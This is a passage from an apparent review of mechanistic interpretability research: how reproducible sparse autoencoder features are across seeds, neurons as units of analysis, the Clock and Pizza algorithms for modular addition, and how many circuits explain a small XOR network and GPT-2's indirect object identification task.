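Unstable features mostly respond to surface patterns in the text. Their automatic descriptions mention substrings in 38.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% for stable features. The word "phrase" appears in 4.1% of descriptions of unstable features and 32.0% of those of stable ones. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone with 88% accuracy.

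Unstable features also matter less to the model. The researchers switched off groups of stable features and groups of unstable features four times as large. They made the unstable groups larger to compensate for those features being active less often, on an average of 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Even so, removing the unstable features changed the reconstruction only slightly and increased GPT-2's prediction error modestly, while removing the stable ones did much more damage. An average over ordinary text could still miss a feature that matters a lot in a rare situation.

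The directions of the unstable features were not random either. The region of activation space they occupied as a group in one seed's dictionary could be predicted well from another seed's. Measured by effective rank, this region spanned 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% to 81% for the stable features. It was still high-dimensional, since in a stream of 768 dimensions it would span about 450 to 500.

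To test whether crowding could produce such instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations in 32 dimensions, each the sum of 8 of 100 directions. They placed 80 of the directions generically and the other 20 in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. The features for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the true directions poorly, although the plane itself was partly reproducible.

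That rate is lower than crowding alone would produce. Twenty learned features spread evenly around the plane would be 18 degrees apart, so every direction would have a match within the 45.6-degree limit in every run. The autoencoders probably merged many of the 20, or mixed them with directions outside the plane. In the model, crowding is enough to make features unstable, but the researchers do not claim that it explains every unstable feature in GPT-2.

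A control experiment gives a reason to take the stable features seriously. When autoencoders were trained on the activations of a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, though automatic descriptions of the features could still score highly. Stability therefore depends on something that GPT-2's training put into the activations, and a plausible description of a feature doesn't show that the feature is stable.

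### Getting the seeds to agree

If the objective leaves several dictionaries equally good, one remedy is to add a preference among them. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) penalised the squared size of the autoencoder's weights, similar to the preference for small weights that singled out one geometry for some networks in the previous section. They tested TopK autoencoders on Pythia-70M with three seeds and the strict matching rule. With the penalty, the fraction of live features (those whose encoder and decoder directions still roughly agree) shared across seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%.

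However, the penalty killed about 90% of the features. At k = 40, 1,699 of 16,384 were left. A 35% share of 1,699 is about 600 features, compared with at most about 330 before, so much of the improvement comes from the smaller denominator. Jedryszek and Crook suspect, but did not test, that an ordinary autoencoder with around 1,500 features would learn much the same dictionary, which would fit the finding that smaller dictionaries agree more.

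They also tried steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the residual stream while the model generates text. A judge model rated 13.0% of attempts successful with the penalty and 6.3% without it. But only 185 of the 300 features sampled from the autoencoder with the penalty had a valid description to judge against, compared with all 300 from the ordinary one. If we count features without a valid description as failures, the success rate with the penalty falls to 8.0%, only slightly above the 6.3% without it.

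Their experiments on handwritten digits show that the percentage of shared features can depend heavily on how a match is defined. Without the weight penalty, 48% of features had a close match by decoder direction alone, but only 1.7% passed the strict rule.

Gerasimov and colleagues used a more direct method. They pooled the features from many runs, removed duplicates, and initialized a new autoencoder with the features that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations almost as well as a standard autoencoder and was more stable. The drawback is that producing one dictionary requires training several.

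### Using the neurons instead

Analysing neurons directly also avoids dependence on the random seed, because it requires no trained dictionary. The nonlinearity already singles out the neurons of each MLP as axes, so everyone who analyses the same network gets the same ones. Researchers moved away from neurons because they seemed impossible to interpret. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, since many neurons respond to mixtures of apparently unrelated inputs. The standard example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

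Several results in 2026 challenged this view. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared circuits built from neurons with circuits built from autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B. The task was to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are". They ranked all units by their estimated effect on the model's preference for the correct verb form, kept the top ones, and replaced the activations of the rest with their averages. A circuit is faithful if the model still prefers the correct form.

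Earlier comparisons used the MLP's output as the neuron baseline, but that vector is in the coordinates of the residual stream, which can be rotated freely. Circuits built from the hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than those built from MLP outputs, though still somewhat larger than those built from autoencoder features. The remaining gap closed when Arora and colleagues replaced their ranking method, Integrated Gradients, with RelP, which estimates effects from a linear approximation of the network around each input. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness.

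So the apparent advantage of learned features came partly from the choice of baseline and partly from the ranking method. However, the main test is narrow, and a small circuit isn't necessarily readable. On readability, Arora and colleagues offer a case study in which a model is given a city and names the capital of its state. Small groups of neurons carry out the step from city to state, and steering those neurons changes the answer.

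In October 2026, Cammarata proposed in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons mostly group related things together, and that the field had misread its best-known examples. On this view, the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had judged only 1.7% of neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL to be interpretable.

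The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, cautions that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. A recheck of GPT-2 XL itself, reported in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, gives a better comparison. With modern tools, Cammarata found one main meaning for about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons. The network had not changed since 2023, so the increase must come from better tools, a looser standard, or both. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look mixed. Cammarata concedes that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

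Measurements that don't rely on a judgement of "one thing" are more informative here. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents describe each neuron they studied. Given the description, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, but this was an easy test because the comparison was with random text. In a harder test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues still found some neurons with several unrelated roles.

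Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, studied what MLP neurons add to the residual stream rather than what activates them. Each neuron always adds a multiple of one fixed vector. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is a weaker claim than saying that a neuron has only one meaning across all inputs, because a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different inputs.

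In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do, but are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Neurons give an analyst fixed axes inside the MLPs but not in the residual stream or the attention heads, though each neuron's output vector marks one direction in the stream. Nanda's other objection, in the Hindustan Times report, is that an account of what each neuron mostly does may leave out what it does in combination with others. This objection applies even inside the MLPs.

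### When every seed would agree

Some researchers hoped to list all of a model's features and use the list to verify, for example, that the model will never lie. Disagreement between seeds undermines that plan, because if one dictionary has no feature for deception, a dictionary trained with another seed might. The missing feature is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't represent deception. Knowing all the weights and activations wouldn't solve this problem, since every autoencoder in these experiments had access to the same activations.

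But the disagreement says little about the network's algorithm. The network computes its outputs in the same way whichever dictionary an analyst trains. Nor would perfect agreement identify the algorithm, as the XOR network shows. Its hidden states on the four binary inputs are (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). Among two-feature autoencoders that reconstruct these states exactly, the lowest total L1 norm comes from setting the decoder's bias c to (1, 0) and using these features:

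- f1 = ReLU(1 − h1), with direction (−1, 0)
- f2 = √2 · ReLU(h2), with direction (1, 1)/√2

The total is 1 + 0 + 0 + 1.41 = 2.41, compared with 5 for the neurons' own activations. No other pair of directions gives a total this low, so every seed that reached the optimum would produce these two features. The first is active only when neither input is 1, and the second only when both are. The network's output is 1 − f1 − f2/√2, which can be read as the rule "start from 1, subtract 1 if neither input is 1, and subtract 1 if both are".

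This rule differs from both counting with a carry and "OR and not AND", yet if we copy f1 or f2 from one input to another, the raw output always matches it. A perfectly reproducible dictionary would therefore add a third reading of the same network, with a feature for "neither input is 1" that doesn't match either neuron's activations.

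## Modular addition solved by different algorithms

The XOR network is a single set of weights that fits several descriptions. Training can also produce separate networks that reach the same answers in different ways. The standard example is modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers, dividing the sum by a fixed number p, and keeping the remainder. With p = 12 this is clock arithmetic, so 9 + 5 = 2. Researchers can inspect every weight in these small networks, but they still disagree about whether the networks run one algorithm or two.

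### Putting numbers on a circle

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59. Each network learns a vector, called an embedding, for every number from 0 to 58. It receives the embeddings of two numbers a and b, computes a score, called a logit, for each possible answer c, and predicts the answer with the highest logit.

Training often arranges the embeddings in circles. In suitable axes, the number t then has the position

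E(t) = (cos wt, sin wt), with w = 2πk/p

The whole number k is the frequency, the number of times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 go round the circle. Adding p to t moves the point through k full turns and back to where it was, so numbers with the same remainder after division by p share a point. A network usually has several circles with different frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the choice of frequencies to the random starting weights.

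### Clock and Pizza

The Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had already described, adds the two angles. This requires multiplying the coordinates of one number by those of the other:

- cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb = cos w(a + b)
- sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb = sin w(a + b)

Attention can supply such products, because a head multiplies each token's value by a weight that depends on other tokens. The network then takes the inner product of the new point with the position of each candidate c. For one frequency, this gives logits proportional to

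cos w(a + b − c)

which is largest when c is the correct answer.

The Pizza algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues discovered, avoids multiplication. It starts with the midpoint of the two embeddings:

(E(a) + E(b))/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

This point lies inside the circle, like a topping on a pizza, on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on a + b. But the line's angle is half of w(a + b), and the factor in front can be negative, which moves the point to the other side of the centre.

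Absolute values solve both problems. For any angle θ, |cos θ| − |sin θ| is roughly cos 2θ, so subtracting the absolute values of the midpoint's two coordinates doubles the angle and removes the sign. The same calculation in axes turned by 45 degrees gives roughly sin 2θ. ReLU neurons can compute absolute values, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The resulting logits are proportional to

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

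Trained networks double the angle more accurately than this. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, found that the neurons for one frequency respond to the midpoint along many roughly evenly spaced directions, and that a neuron with direction φ writes to the logits with direction 2φ. The sum of their outputs approximates an integral exactly proportional to cos w(a + b − c). In the network they studied most closely, the error was 3% to 5%.

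Pizza's extra factor depends on how far apart a and b are on the circle. When p = 12 and k = 1, the sums 6 + 6, 8 + 4 and 9 + 3 all equal 0. Clock gives the answer 0 a logit of 1 for all three sums, while Pizza gives it 1, 0.5 and 0 respectively. Because 9 and 3 are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is the centre, and Pizza gives all twelve answers a logit of 0, so they tie. Clock still picks 0 for 9 + 3, with a logit of 1 against 0.87 for the neighbouring answers 1 and 11.

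### How several frequencies repair Pizza

Adding ordinary Pizza circles with other frequencies doesn't fully fix 9 + 3 modulo 12. If the frequency k is odd, 9 and 3 are opposite each other on the circle and every answer ties. If k is even, the factor is 1, but the wave repeats at least every six numbers, so the correct answer, 0, ties with 6.

With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite on any circle, and a pair nearly opposite on one circle can be much closer on another. The Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues analysed had main frequencies of 17, 3 and 44. For two numbers that differ by 26, the factors on these circles are 0.03, 0.53 and 0.34. With the first circle alone, the correct answer's logit exceeds the next highest by only 0.00015, so a tiny error could change the prediction. Adding the logits from all three circles with equal weight increases this gap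 to 0.07, about 500 times as much. In the trained network, accuracy was 32.8% with only one circle kept and 91.4% with three.

The same network contained a second remedy, which does work for 9 + 3. Each main circle had a partner with doubled angles, which Zhong and colleagues call an accompanying pizza. Doubling the angles brings opposite points together, so 9 and 3 are both at 180 degrees. The network takes the midpoint on this partner circle and compares it, with the sign reversed, to the positions of the answers on the main circle. This adds

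−cos w(a − b) · cos w(a + b − c)

to the logits. For 9 + 3 the first part is 1, so the answer 0 wins.

The partner circle does not work alone, because it gives the correct answer the lowest logit when a = b. But if we add half of its contribution to the Pizza logits, the factor in front of cos w(a + b − c) becomes |cos(w(a − b)/2)| − ½ cos w(a − b). This factor always lies between 0.5 and 0.75, so the total looks much more like Clock's logits.

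### Telling the two apart in trained networks

Zhong and colleagues compared one-layer transformers that had ordinary attention with ones that had constant attention, which gives every token the same weight and can therefore only add the embeddings. They used two metrics to tell the Clock algorithm from the Pizza algorithm.

Gradient symmetricity is the average cosine similarity between a logit's gradients with respect to E(a) and E(b). Pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so the two gradients are identical and the metric is 1. In Clock, the effect of changing E(a) depends on E(b) and vice versa, so the gradients generally differ.

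Distance irrelevance measures how little the correct answer's logit depends on a − b. It is the standard deviation of that logit among input pairs with the same difference, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. Pizza networks typically score below 0.4 and Clock networks above it.

| Measurement | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
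| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

The logits also suggest that the constant-attention network uses the Pizza algorithm. After isolating one circle in the network, Zhong and colleagues found that the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula for about 75%. The two formulas are so similar that the Clock formula would account for about 80% of the variance even in perfect Pizza logits, so the 75% isn't evidence that the network partly uses the Clock algorithm.

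Zhong and colleagues then trained networks that mixed ordinary and constant attention in varying proportions. At a fixed width of 128, networks switched from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention rose. Wider networks switched at a larger share. They suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but helps attention less, because an attention weight is a single number however wide the network is. Some networks seemed to be hybrids, possibly using Clock on some circles and Pizza on others.

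These results cover only networks whose embeddings form circles, which were 34% of the trained one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Other networks' embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of those networks for later work.

### Same answers, different functions

A Clock network and a Pizza network can both answer every sum correctly, but their logits differ. They therefore compute different functions, so no parameter symmetry could turn one into the other. The difference in architecture doesn't by itself rule out a symmetry, because ordinary attention becomes constant when its query weights are zero.

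However, the procedure can't always be identified from the logits. Yip and colleagues fitted both formulas to the logits of a constant-attention network, where attention can't multiply. The Clock formula fitted better, with an R² of 0.98 compared with 0.86 for Pizza. They traced this to the doubled frequencies, which compensate for Pizza's weakness on nearly opposite pairs. To identify the procedure, they split ReLU(x) into x/2 and |x|/2 and measured the contribution of the absolute-value part alone. The Pizza formula then had an R² of 0.99 and the Clock formula 0.85.

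A network can thus use Pizza's midpoint and absolute values and still produce nearly Clock-like logits. Zhong and colleagues' distance irrelevance would be an unreliable way to identify such a network's algorithm, because it is calculated only from the logits.

### One algorithm at a coarser level

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

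The exact theorem splits a problem with a large modulus into problems with smaller ones that share no factors. Since 12 = 3 × 4, we can find 9 + 8 modulo 12 from the sum's remainders when divided by 3 and by 4. Dividing 17 by 3 leaves 2, so the answer must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. Dividing 17 by 4 leaves 1, so the answer must also be 1, 5 or 9. Only 5 is on both lists, which mathematicians call cosets.

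A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split this way, so McCracken and colleagues replace cosets with approximate cosets, sets of numbers that lie close together on one of the network's circles. With frequency k = 17 and modulus p = 59, neighbours on the circle differ by 7, because 17 × 7 = 119 is one more than a multiple of 59. An approximate coset around the answer c therefore contains numbers such as c − 14, c − 7, c, c + 7 and c + 14. On a circle with another frequency, different numbers lie close to c. When the network combines a few circles, c is the only answer that gets strong support from all of them.

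The account makes a quantitative prediction. McCracken and colleagues prove that if a network picks m frequencies at random, then with probability at least ρ the correct answer leads every other by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For an even chance of a lead above a tenth of the maximum logit (ρ = 0.5, δ = 0.1), four frequencies are enough when n = 59, and eight when n = 5,900. The number of frequencies should therefore grow with the logarithm of the modulus, and it did in the networks they trained. They also replaced neurons with fitted waves in networks of one to four layers and found that accuracy usually survived.

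The theorem assumes that every frequency contributes at full strength, as in Clock. The proof doesn't directly apply to Pizza, whose factor weakens some contributions. The logarithmic count also fails for networks with a single hidden layer and no learned embeddings, which use all of the roughly n/2 available frequencies.

This account covers both Clock and Pizza but leaves out the difference between them. In both, the network chooses a few frequencies and builds waves that pick out approximate cosets containing the answer. That description is too coarse to predict which sums the network will get wrong if we keep only one circle. Under Clock, the errors should not depend on a − b, while under Pizza they should concentrate on nearly opposite pairs.

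McCracken and colleagues accept something close to this. They compare Clock and Pizza to two implementations of breadth-first search (a standard method for exploring a graph) that store their data in different structures. In an appendix, they use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical form of that procedure. They place their account at the level of the problem, where systems with different procedures can share a description. An even coarser description, "it adds modulo 59", would cover every successful network, including those without circles.

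A coarse description can still be useful. The Chinese Remainder account predicts how many frequencies a new network will need, which the description "it adds modulo 59" doesn't. Researchers also don't agree on where an algorithm ends and its implementation begins. Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, keep the circular computation fixed and vary how many neurons carry it out. By equalising the size of each neuron's learning signal, they raised the effective number of neurons in one layer from about 154 to 254 out of 256. They call this a change of circuit, not of algorithm, but still treat Pizza as an alternative computation.

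In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, a follow-up from McCracken's group, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) challenge the distinction empirically. They examined the inputs to the MLP neurons, just before ReLU, in the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. If attention had already added the angles, these inputs should trace a circle for each frequency. In the frequency they plotted, the inputs instead formed the same filled disc as in a Pizza network, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variance. They conclude that the pure Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

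If that is right, the two algorithms are still different, but the networks labelled "Clock" mostly don't run Clock. The evidence is good but incomplete. Across hundreds of networks, the constant-attention and ordinary-attention types had nearly the same distribution of number pairs that most activated their neurons, with a distance of 0.02 to 0.03 between them. But the distance in gradient symmetricity was 0.78, which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues call a very strong difference. They also found that some neurons in the ordinary-attention networks receive an additional wave that depends on a + b, which they attribute to attention acting as a weak nonlinearity. The trained networks may therefore range from plain averaging to using a little multiplication.

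### Comparing algorithms without naming them

Everyone in this debate had to write down candidate algorithms before comparing networks. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to determine whether two networks share an interpretation without first stating what it is. An interpretation here is an algorithm described at some chosen level of detail.

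They call a network that fits an interpretation one of its implementations, and treat two interpretations as equivalent if they have the same implementations. Nobody can list every implementation, so their test, called Congruity, works with samples:

1. Create variants of each model by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task.
2. Run the models and their variants on the same inputs and record their hidden activations.
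3. Measure how accurately a linear map can predict one network's activations from another's, in both directions.
4. Check whether the first model is at least as close to its own variant as to the second model. Record 1 if so and 0 if not. Do the same for the second model and add the two results.
5. Repeat with new variants and average the totals. If the average is s, the score is 1 − |s − 1|.

If the models share an interpretation, a model's own variant should be the closer one only about half the time, so s and the score are both about 1. If the interpretations differ, its own variant should nearly always be closer, which gives an s of 2 and a score of 0.

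Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task where they knew the right answer. The network receives ten numbers between 1 and 10 and must decide whether each number appears exactly once. They designed six solutions:

- Four sort the list first. They then check, respectively, that neighbouring numbers differ by a constant amount, that a descending list becomes constant after adding each number's position, that pairing the list with its reverse gives constant sums, or that odd and even numbers alternate.
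- Two look for duplicates. One does so directly, and the other first replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list.

They compiled each solution into a transformer, then trained 100 variants of it to respond to interventions as the original solution would. The variants had 2 to 6 layers and widths from 32 to 2,048. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

Variants of the same solution received high scores. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and duplicate-finding groups. A score of 0.43 means that the model's own variant was closer in about 79% of comparisons. Sun and Toneva describe the 0.43 as the average of a four-by-four grid, which would include each solution's comparison with itself. If those four self-comparisons score close to 1, different sorting solutions average only about 0.24 with each other.

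The intermediate congruity score fits the idea that an algorithm can be described at different levels of detail. "Sort, then check" describes all four sorting solutions, while a more detailed description distinguishes them. Researchers must still decide how much similarity counts as the same algorithm.

### GPT-2 and Pythia

The second experiment used pretrained language models and the indirect object identification task. For example, a sentence introduces John and Mary and stops after "John gave the drink to", and the model should complete it with "Mary". Earlier circuit studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium solve this task with one circuit and that Pythia models of various sizes share a different one.

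Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside the known circuit with those heads' outputs on a sentence in which the names had swapped roles. They compared activations on 200 sentences. The average score was 0.13 between the two families, 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other. A couple of cross-family pairs, such as Pythia-160M and GPT-2 medium, scored higher than expected, for unclear reasons.

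The high scores within families are more impressive because those models differ greatly in size. They support one of the method's intended uses, interpreting a small model and carrying the conclusions over to a large one. The low score between families is harder to interpret because GPT-2 and Pythia differ in their training data and position encoding as well as their circuits. Two families are too few to tell which of these differences lowered the score. A better test would compare two models from different families with the same known circuit, or two from one family with different circuits.

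We also can't compare scores across experiments. When Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 doing ordinary next-word prediction with GPT-2 identifying parts of speech, they got a score of 0.48, higher than the average within the sorting group. These are different tasks, so a score of about 0.5 doesn't by itself indicate a shared algorithm.

### Dependence on circuits and linear maps

Creating variants requires knowing which parts of a model don't matter for the task. In the language-model experiment, this information came from published circuits. Sun and Toneva reply that the method needs only a list of parts that can each be removed without changing the behaviour, not a minimal circuit, which is computationally hard to find. Such a list is much easier to produce, but it can be misleading. If two heads can stand in for each other, each looks unimportant when tested alone, even though removing both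 would break the behaviour.

Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the choice of variants also sets the level of description. Small changes to unimportant heads define a narrow interpretation, and larger changes define a broader one. Sun and Toneva prove that the distance between two interpretations is at most the sum of the dissimilarity of the networks' activations, the spread of each interpretation's implementations, and error terms. A broad interpretation has widely spread implementations, so even very similar activations don't guarantee that two broad interpretations are close.

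Rotations and other invertible linear changes of coordinates don't affect linear similarity, which removes much of the ambiguity in a layer's axes. But networks that compute the same function can still have geometries that no linear map can align, for instance because of idle ReLU neurons. Their linear similarity could then be lower for reasons unrelated to the algorithm.

Two Pizza networks trained on modular addition give a sharper example if one has a circle of frequency 3 and the other a circle of frequency 17. Waves with different frequencies are uncorrelated over all 59 numbers, so no linear map can predict the points on one circle from those on the other. Variants made by altering a network's unimportant parts would keep its frequency. Each network would therefore look much closer to its own variants than to the other network, and the Congruity score should be low, even though both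 networks average two points and double the angle.

A broader set of variants, including Pizza networks with other frequencies, could correct this. Sun and Toneva had such a set in the permutation experiment, where they trained new networks to follow each solution. But they could do so only because they had written the solutions themselves, and the test is meant to compare networks whose algorithms nobody has written down.

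## Counting the explanations of one small XOR network

Clock and Pizza describe networks with different weights. Méloux and colleagues asked how many explanations fit a single network. They trained a network to compute XOR that was small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation of a certain type. Even with access to every weight and activation, they found tens of thousands of explanations that fit.

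### Two ways to search

The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons, and one output. That makes 6 + 9 + 3 = 18 connections, so there are 2^18 = 262,144 ways to choose which to keep. Interpretability researchers usually look for explanations in one of two orders, and Méloux and colleagues tried both.

The circuit-first search looks for a part of the network that computes XOR by itself. A circuit passes if it gives the right answer on every input. An interpretation of the circuit then assigns each neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and a rule for reading the neuron's activation as 0 or 1. The interpretation passes if each neuron's reading matches what its gate returns for the readings of its inputs. For example, if an AND neuron's inputs read as 1 and 0, its own activation must read as 0.

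The algorithm-first search starts from an algorithm that computes XOR with logic gates and looks for groups of neurons that could hold the algorithm's intermediate values. A mapping between algorithm and neurons passes if its interchange accuracy is 100%. This test runs the whole network, whereas the circuit test runs only part of it.

| | Circuit first | Algorithm first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanations of the three-neuron-wide network | 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in all | 159 minimal mappings, across two algorithms |
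| Median count with hidden layers of 2 neurons | 38 | 8 |
| Median count with hidden layers of 5 neurons | 910,000 | 3,700 |

These counts leave out trivial duplicates. If we relabel a neuron's high activations as 0 and its low ones as 1, an AND gate becomes a NAND gate, but the explanation is the same. With six hidden neurons, counting these relabelings separately could make each interpretation appear up to 2^6 = 64 times. Requiring a mapping to be minimal, meaning that it includes no neuron it could do without, prevents idle neurons from producing extra mappings.

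A single circuit can have hundreds of interpretations partly because activations are continuous, and we can choose different cut-offs for reading them as 0 or 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 on (0, 0), 0.5 on (0, 1) and (1, 0), and 0.9 on (1, 1). The neuron computes OR if we put the cut-off at 0.3, and AND if we put it at 0.7. The consistency test rules out many combinations of such choices, but six neurons with three acceptable readings each would still give 3^6 = 729 interpretations.

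### Wider networks and other tasks

The counts grow quickly with width, as the table shows, partly because wider networks have many more subsets of connections. A network with two hidden layers of two neurons has 10 connections and about a thousand subsets of them, while one with two hidden layers of five has 40 connections and about a trillion subsets. But small networks are usually ambiguous too. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping.

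Longer training and added noise didn't remove the ambiguity. Training one network on several Boolean functions at once lowered the number of explanations, perhaps because it left fewer spare neurons. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 circuits in a small sub-network of a handwritten-digit classifier, so the ambiguity isn't limited to logic gates.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* (2026) varied the architecture and training of small networks on Boolean tasks to investigate when circuits are unique. Wider hidden layers again produced many more equivalent circuits. An L1 penalty and other methods that encourage sparsity correlated only weakly with uniqueness, even though sparsity is the obvious remedy. Simpler tasks reduced the networks to one causal pathway but with increasingly redundant circuits, so many circuits can coexist with a single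 pathway.

### How many algorithms are there?

The 159 mappings involve only two algorithms, so each algorithm has about 80 locations on average. Most of the ambiguity is about where the network computes something rather than what it computes. The algorithm is still ambiguous, though, because both candidates get a perfect score on the same network.

The 45,543 interpretations are harder to sort. Zero error is the only requirement for a circuit, so the 85 circuits can include both a circuit and a larger one that contains it. Each circuit has an average of 535.8 interpretations, which all describe the same neurons and connections, so they can't differ in location and some may hardly differ at all.

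For example, suppose one neuron computes OR, another computes AND, and a third combines them into XOR. The third neuron's gate could be "OR and not AND" or "exactly one of OR and AND". These gates differ only when OR is 0 and AND is 1, which never happens because AND implies OR, so a consistency test on the four ordinary inputs can't distinguish them. An intervention that sets OR to 0 and AND to 1 can, provided the network's response to a state it never normally reaches counts as evidence.

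So 45,543 combinations of a circuit and labels for its gates pass the tests. They probably include far fewer procedures that a programmer would call different, though the 159 mappings show that there are at least two.

### Would stricter tests help?

Running a circuit alone is a weak test, because a part can compute XOR by itself without being what the full network relies on. Suppose two parts of a network, P and Q, each output 1 when XOR is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds their outputs and outputs 1 if the total is above 0.5. Then P alone, Q alone, and P and Q together all pass the test, which makes three perfect circuits.

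Stricter tests leave only one of these explanations. If we delete P from the full network, Q still gives the right answers, so P isn't the whole explanation, and neither is Q. An interchange intervention shows the same thing. Suppose XOR is true for the base input and false for the source input. If we copy only P's output from the source to the base, the total is 0 + 1 = 1, so the answer stays true when it should become false. If we copy both outputs, it becomes false.

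If we add a third part, N, which outputs −1 when XOR is true, the total is again 1 or 0, but the stricter tests no longer identify a single part that computes XOR. The network fails if we delete either P or Q, because N cancels the one that remains. Replacing the output of either P or Q with its output on another input always changes the network's answer to the answer for that other input. P and Q therefore each pass every test for being the place where the network computes XOR. One could say that N cancels Q and P provides the answer, or that N cancels P and Q provides it.

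If P counts the inputs and Q takes their absolute difference, as in the two hand-built XOR networks, the tied explanations differ in algorithm as well as location. Testing a wider range of inputs could break the tie, because P and Q give different outputs on (0.5, 0.5). For instance, if N is the exact negative of P, the full network's output at that point matches Q's but not P's.

Stricter criteria would therefore lower the count in some networks, but not always to one. The 159 mappings had already passed interchange tests inside the full network, so they can't be explained by the weakness of running circuits in isolation. More flexible alignment maps would only make the tests easier to pass. There is also no agreed standard to tighten, because the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation, as Sun and Toneva note.

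### Different circuits in one language model

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but researchers can search for circuits that differ as much as possible. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this for GPT-2 on the indirect object identification task (the sentences about John and Mary). They treated the model as a graph of about 32,500 edges, each carrying one component's output to another. Each search looked for a small set of edges that solves the task with all other edges set to zero, and they penalized it for reusing edges from earlier searches.

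Two of the circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both output the right name every time, yet they share only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appear in either. Across 20 searches, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in every circuit.

Chen and colleagues also proved that such low-overlap circuits must exist under assumptions that make the model approximately linear. Under these assumptions, each edge adds a roughly fixed amount to the scores of the two names. Many different sets of edges have nearly the same total, and small differences between totals don't matter as long as the correct name has the higher score by some margin.

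They conclude that several distinct mechanisms support the task and that all of them are active during normal operation. But the circuits seem less independent than this, judging by some of their own results. Deleting the first circuit's edges from the model leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges, yet accuracy falls to 46%, slightly worse than guessing. A second mechanism that was almost intact should still solve most of the task. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to both circuits, or the model's other remaining edges interfere with the second one. The few edges common to all the searches also contribute a lot to accuracy, since circuits cut down to a core of 11 edges still reach over 90%.

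Chen and colleagues found a circuit of three edges with 86.7% accuracy. It runs from the input to the first MLP, then to the values of one attention head in the eleventh layer, then directly to the output. McDougall and colleagues (2024) had found that this head mainly lowers the probability of words that have already appeared in the text.

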